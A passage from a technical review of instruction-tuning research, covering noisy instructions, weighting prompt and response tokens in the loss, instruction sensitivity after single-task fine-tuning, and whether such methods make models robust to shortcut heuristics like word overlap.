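The paper's results on GSM8K are harder to use. The clean-tuned Qwen 7B scored 80.6% with intact instructions, 12.6% when a quarter were damaged, and 44.6% when all were damaged. The score should not rise with more damage, so something in that test was probably wrong.

Alajrami and colleagues also tuned Llama 3.1 8B on instructions whose words they had completely shuffled. It scored 62.3% on intact BBH prompts, compared with 60.9% for a version tuned on readable instructions. They suggest that a model can often work out the task from the rest of the example. Their test prompts also contained solved examples, so a model that had learned little from instructions could still have worked out what to do. A zero-shot test on a task absent from the tuning data would be more demanding.

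### Weighting the prompt and the response

In standard instruction tuning, a model is trained to predict the response but not the prompt. Chatterjee and colleagues gave each part its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\lambda_p \sum \log P(\text{prompt tokens}) + \lambda_r \sum \log P(\text{response tokens})}{\text{number of tokens with non-zero weight}}.$$

The standard method sets $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. Each combination of base model and instruction dataset was tuned with 35 pairs of these weights, giving 525 tuned models in all. In every combination, the best pair beat the standard one, with an average relative improvement of 6.55%. Mistral 7B tuned on a cleaned version of the Alpaca data gained the most, with its average score on five general benchmarks rising from 53.2 to 64.0.

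That average gain overstates what a user should expect. It compares the standard setting with the best of 35 settings, chosen on the same benchmarks used to measure the gain. The gain was below 5% in nine of the 15 combinations and above 10% in the other six, which pull the average up.

Some of the settings are also nearly the same. When $\lambda_p = 0$, lowering $\lambda_r$ from 1 to 0.4 multiplies the whole loss by 0.4 without moving its minimum. Any difference between those two models must come from how the optimizer handles a smaller loss, or from chance. The method's main change is to add some training on the prompt, and the best setting gave the prompt a non-zero weight in 43 of 75 comparisons.

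Chatterjee and colleagues report that a moderate response weight also made models less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. This is a promising way to improve robustness but not yet an established one, because the same problem of choosing among 35 settings applies.

### Fine-tuning on a single instruction

Varied instructions may not be necessary. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, from August 2026, tested fine-tuning with the same instruction in every training example. This is fine-tuning on one task, not instruction tuning in the usual sense, but it separates the effect of training from the effect of varied prompts.

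The study trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 10,000 query–passage pairs to judge whether a passage answers a search query. It then scored how well each model ranked passages under a set of paraphrased instructions, none identical to the one used in training. Sensitivity, $S$, is the standard deviation of those scores, and the effect of training is $\Delta S = S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}$.

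Before fine-tuning, the larger models were much less sensitive than the smaller ones. Fine-tuning reduced sensitivity by 54 to 71% in the two smaller models, but the change in the 8-billion-parameter model was indistinguishable from zero. On this task, fine-tuning therefore gave the smaller models some of the stability that the larger model already had.

At the largest size, the 8-billion-parameter model's sensitivity differed reliably depending on whether it was trained with a short instruction or one for the same task that strictly defined relevance. Gemma 2 9B showed a difference in the same direction, but it could have been chance, and Mistral 7B did not show the pattern.

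On a second task, judging products against shopping queries, the effect of training depended on how the researchers measured the model's answers. Training seemed to make the 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive to wording when it generated its answers, but not when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two allowed labels. More than 99.8% of the generated answers were valid labels, so unlike many of the format effects described earlier, this increase can't come from answers that the scoring failed to recognize.

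### Robustness to wording and robustness to heuristics

The experiments differ in how much they say about challenge sets:

| Experiment | Tests | HANS, ANLI or PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, tasks and instructions | Held-out task types | ANLI, inside an average |
| Webson and colleagues, datasets and prompts | Held-out datasets | ANLI |
| Sun and colleagues, penalty | MMLU, BIG-bench Lite | None |
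| Yan and colleagues, CoIN | GLUE | None |
| Alajrami and colleagues, noise | MMLU, BBH, GSM8K, toxicity and truthfulness tests | None |
| Chatterjee and colleagues, loss weights | MMLU, BBH and three tests of instruction following and conversation | None |
| *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* | Search and product relevance | None |

CoIN's training data included about 8,000 ANLI items and 2,700 from PAWS, but the researchers tested on neither. Running those tests now would measure performance on datasets used in training.

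Models trained with these remedies have therefore shown some robustness to wording but not to heuristics, and the training objectives give little reason to expect the latter. A model that follows the overlap heuristic gives the same answer under every paraphrase of the instruction, so Sun and colleagues' penalty is zero. The ordinary loss also does little to correct the heuristic, because it gives the right answer on about 89% of the MNLI items that McCoy and colleagues counted as supporting or contradicting it.

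CoIN comes closer to countering the word-overlap heuristic, since its negative cases keep the instruction and change the item. But two NLI items from the same dataset usually differ in their words as well as their answers, so a model could separate them by overlap alone. Negative cases with the same words in a different order, as in PAWS, would discourage the model from relying on overlap.

Symbol tuning replaces the answer words, which weakens a model's reliance on its usual labels but leaves any shortcut in the sentences intact. Focus Instruction Tuning, introduced in 2024, targets such shortcuts. Its training prompts instruct the model to use or ignore a named feature, and the target answer depends on that instruction. For example, in an NLI dataset where "not" usually goes with contradiction, an item could appear once with an instruction to ignore negation words and its true label, and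 again with an instruction to rely on them and the label "contradiction". To answer both versions correctly, the model has to learn to separate the shortcut from the task.

Its developers report that models trained this way could ignore misleading features when asked, including some not named in training. This kind of control is more relevant than consistency across paraphrases, but someone must still recognize the shortcut and mention it in the prompt. A model that is robust in the sense HANS tests would ignore word overlap without being told.
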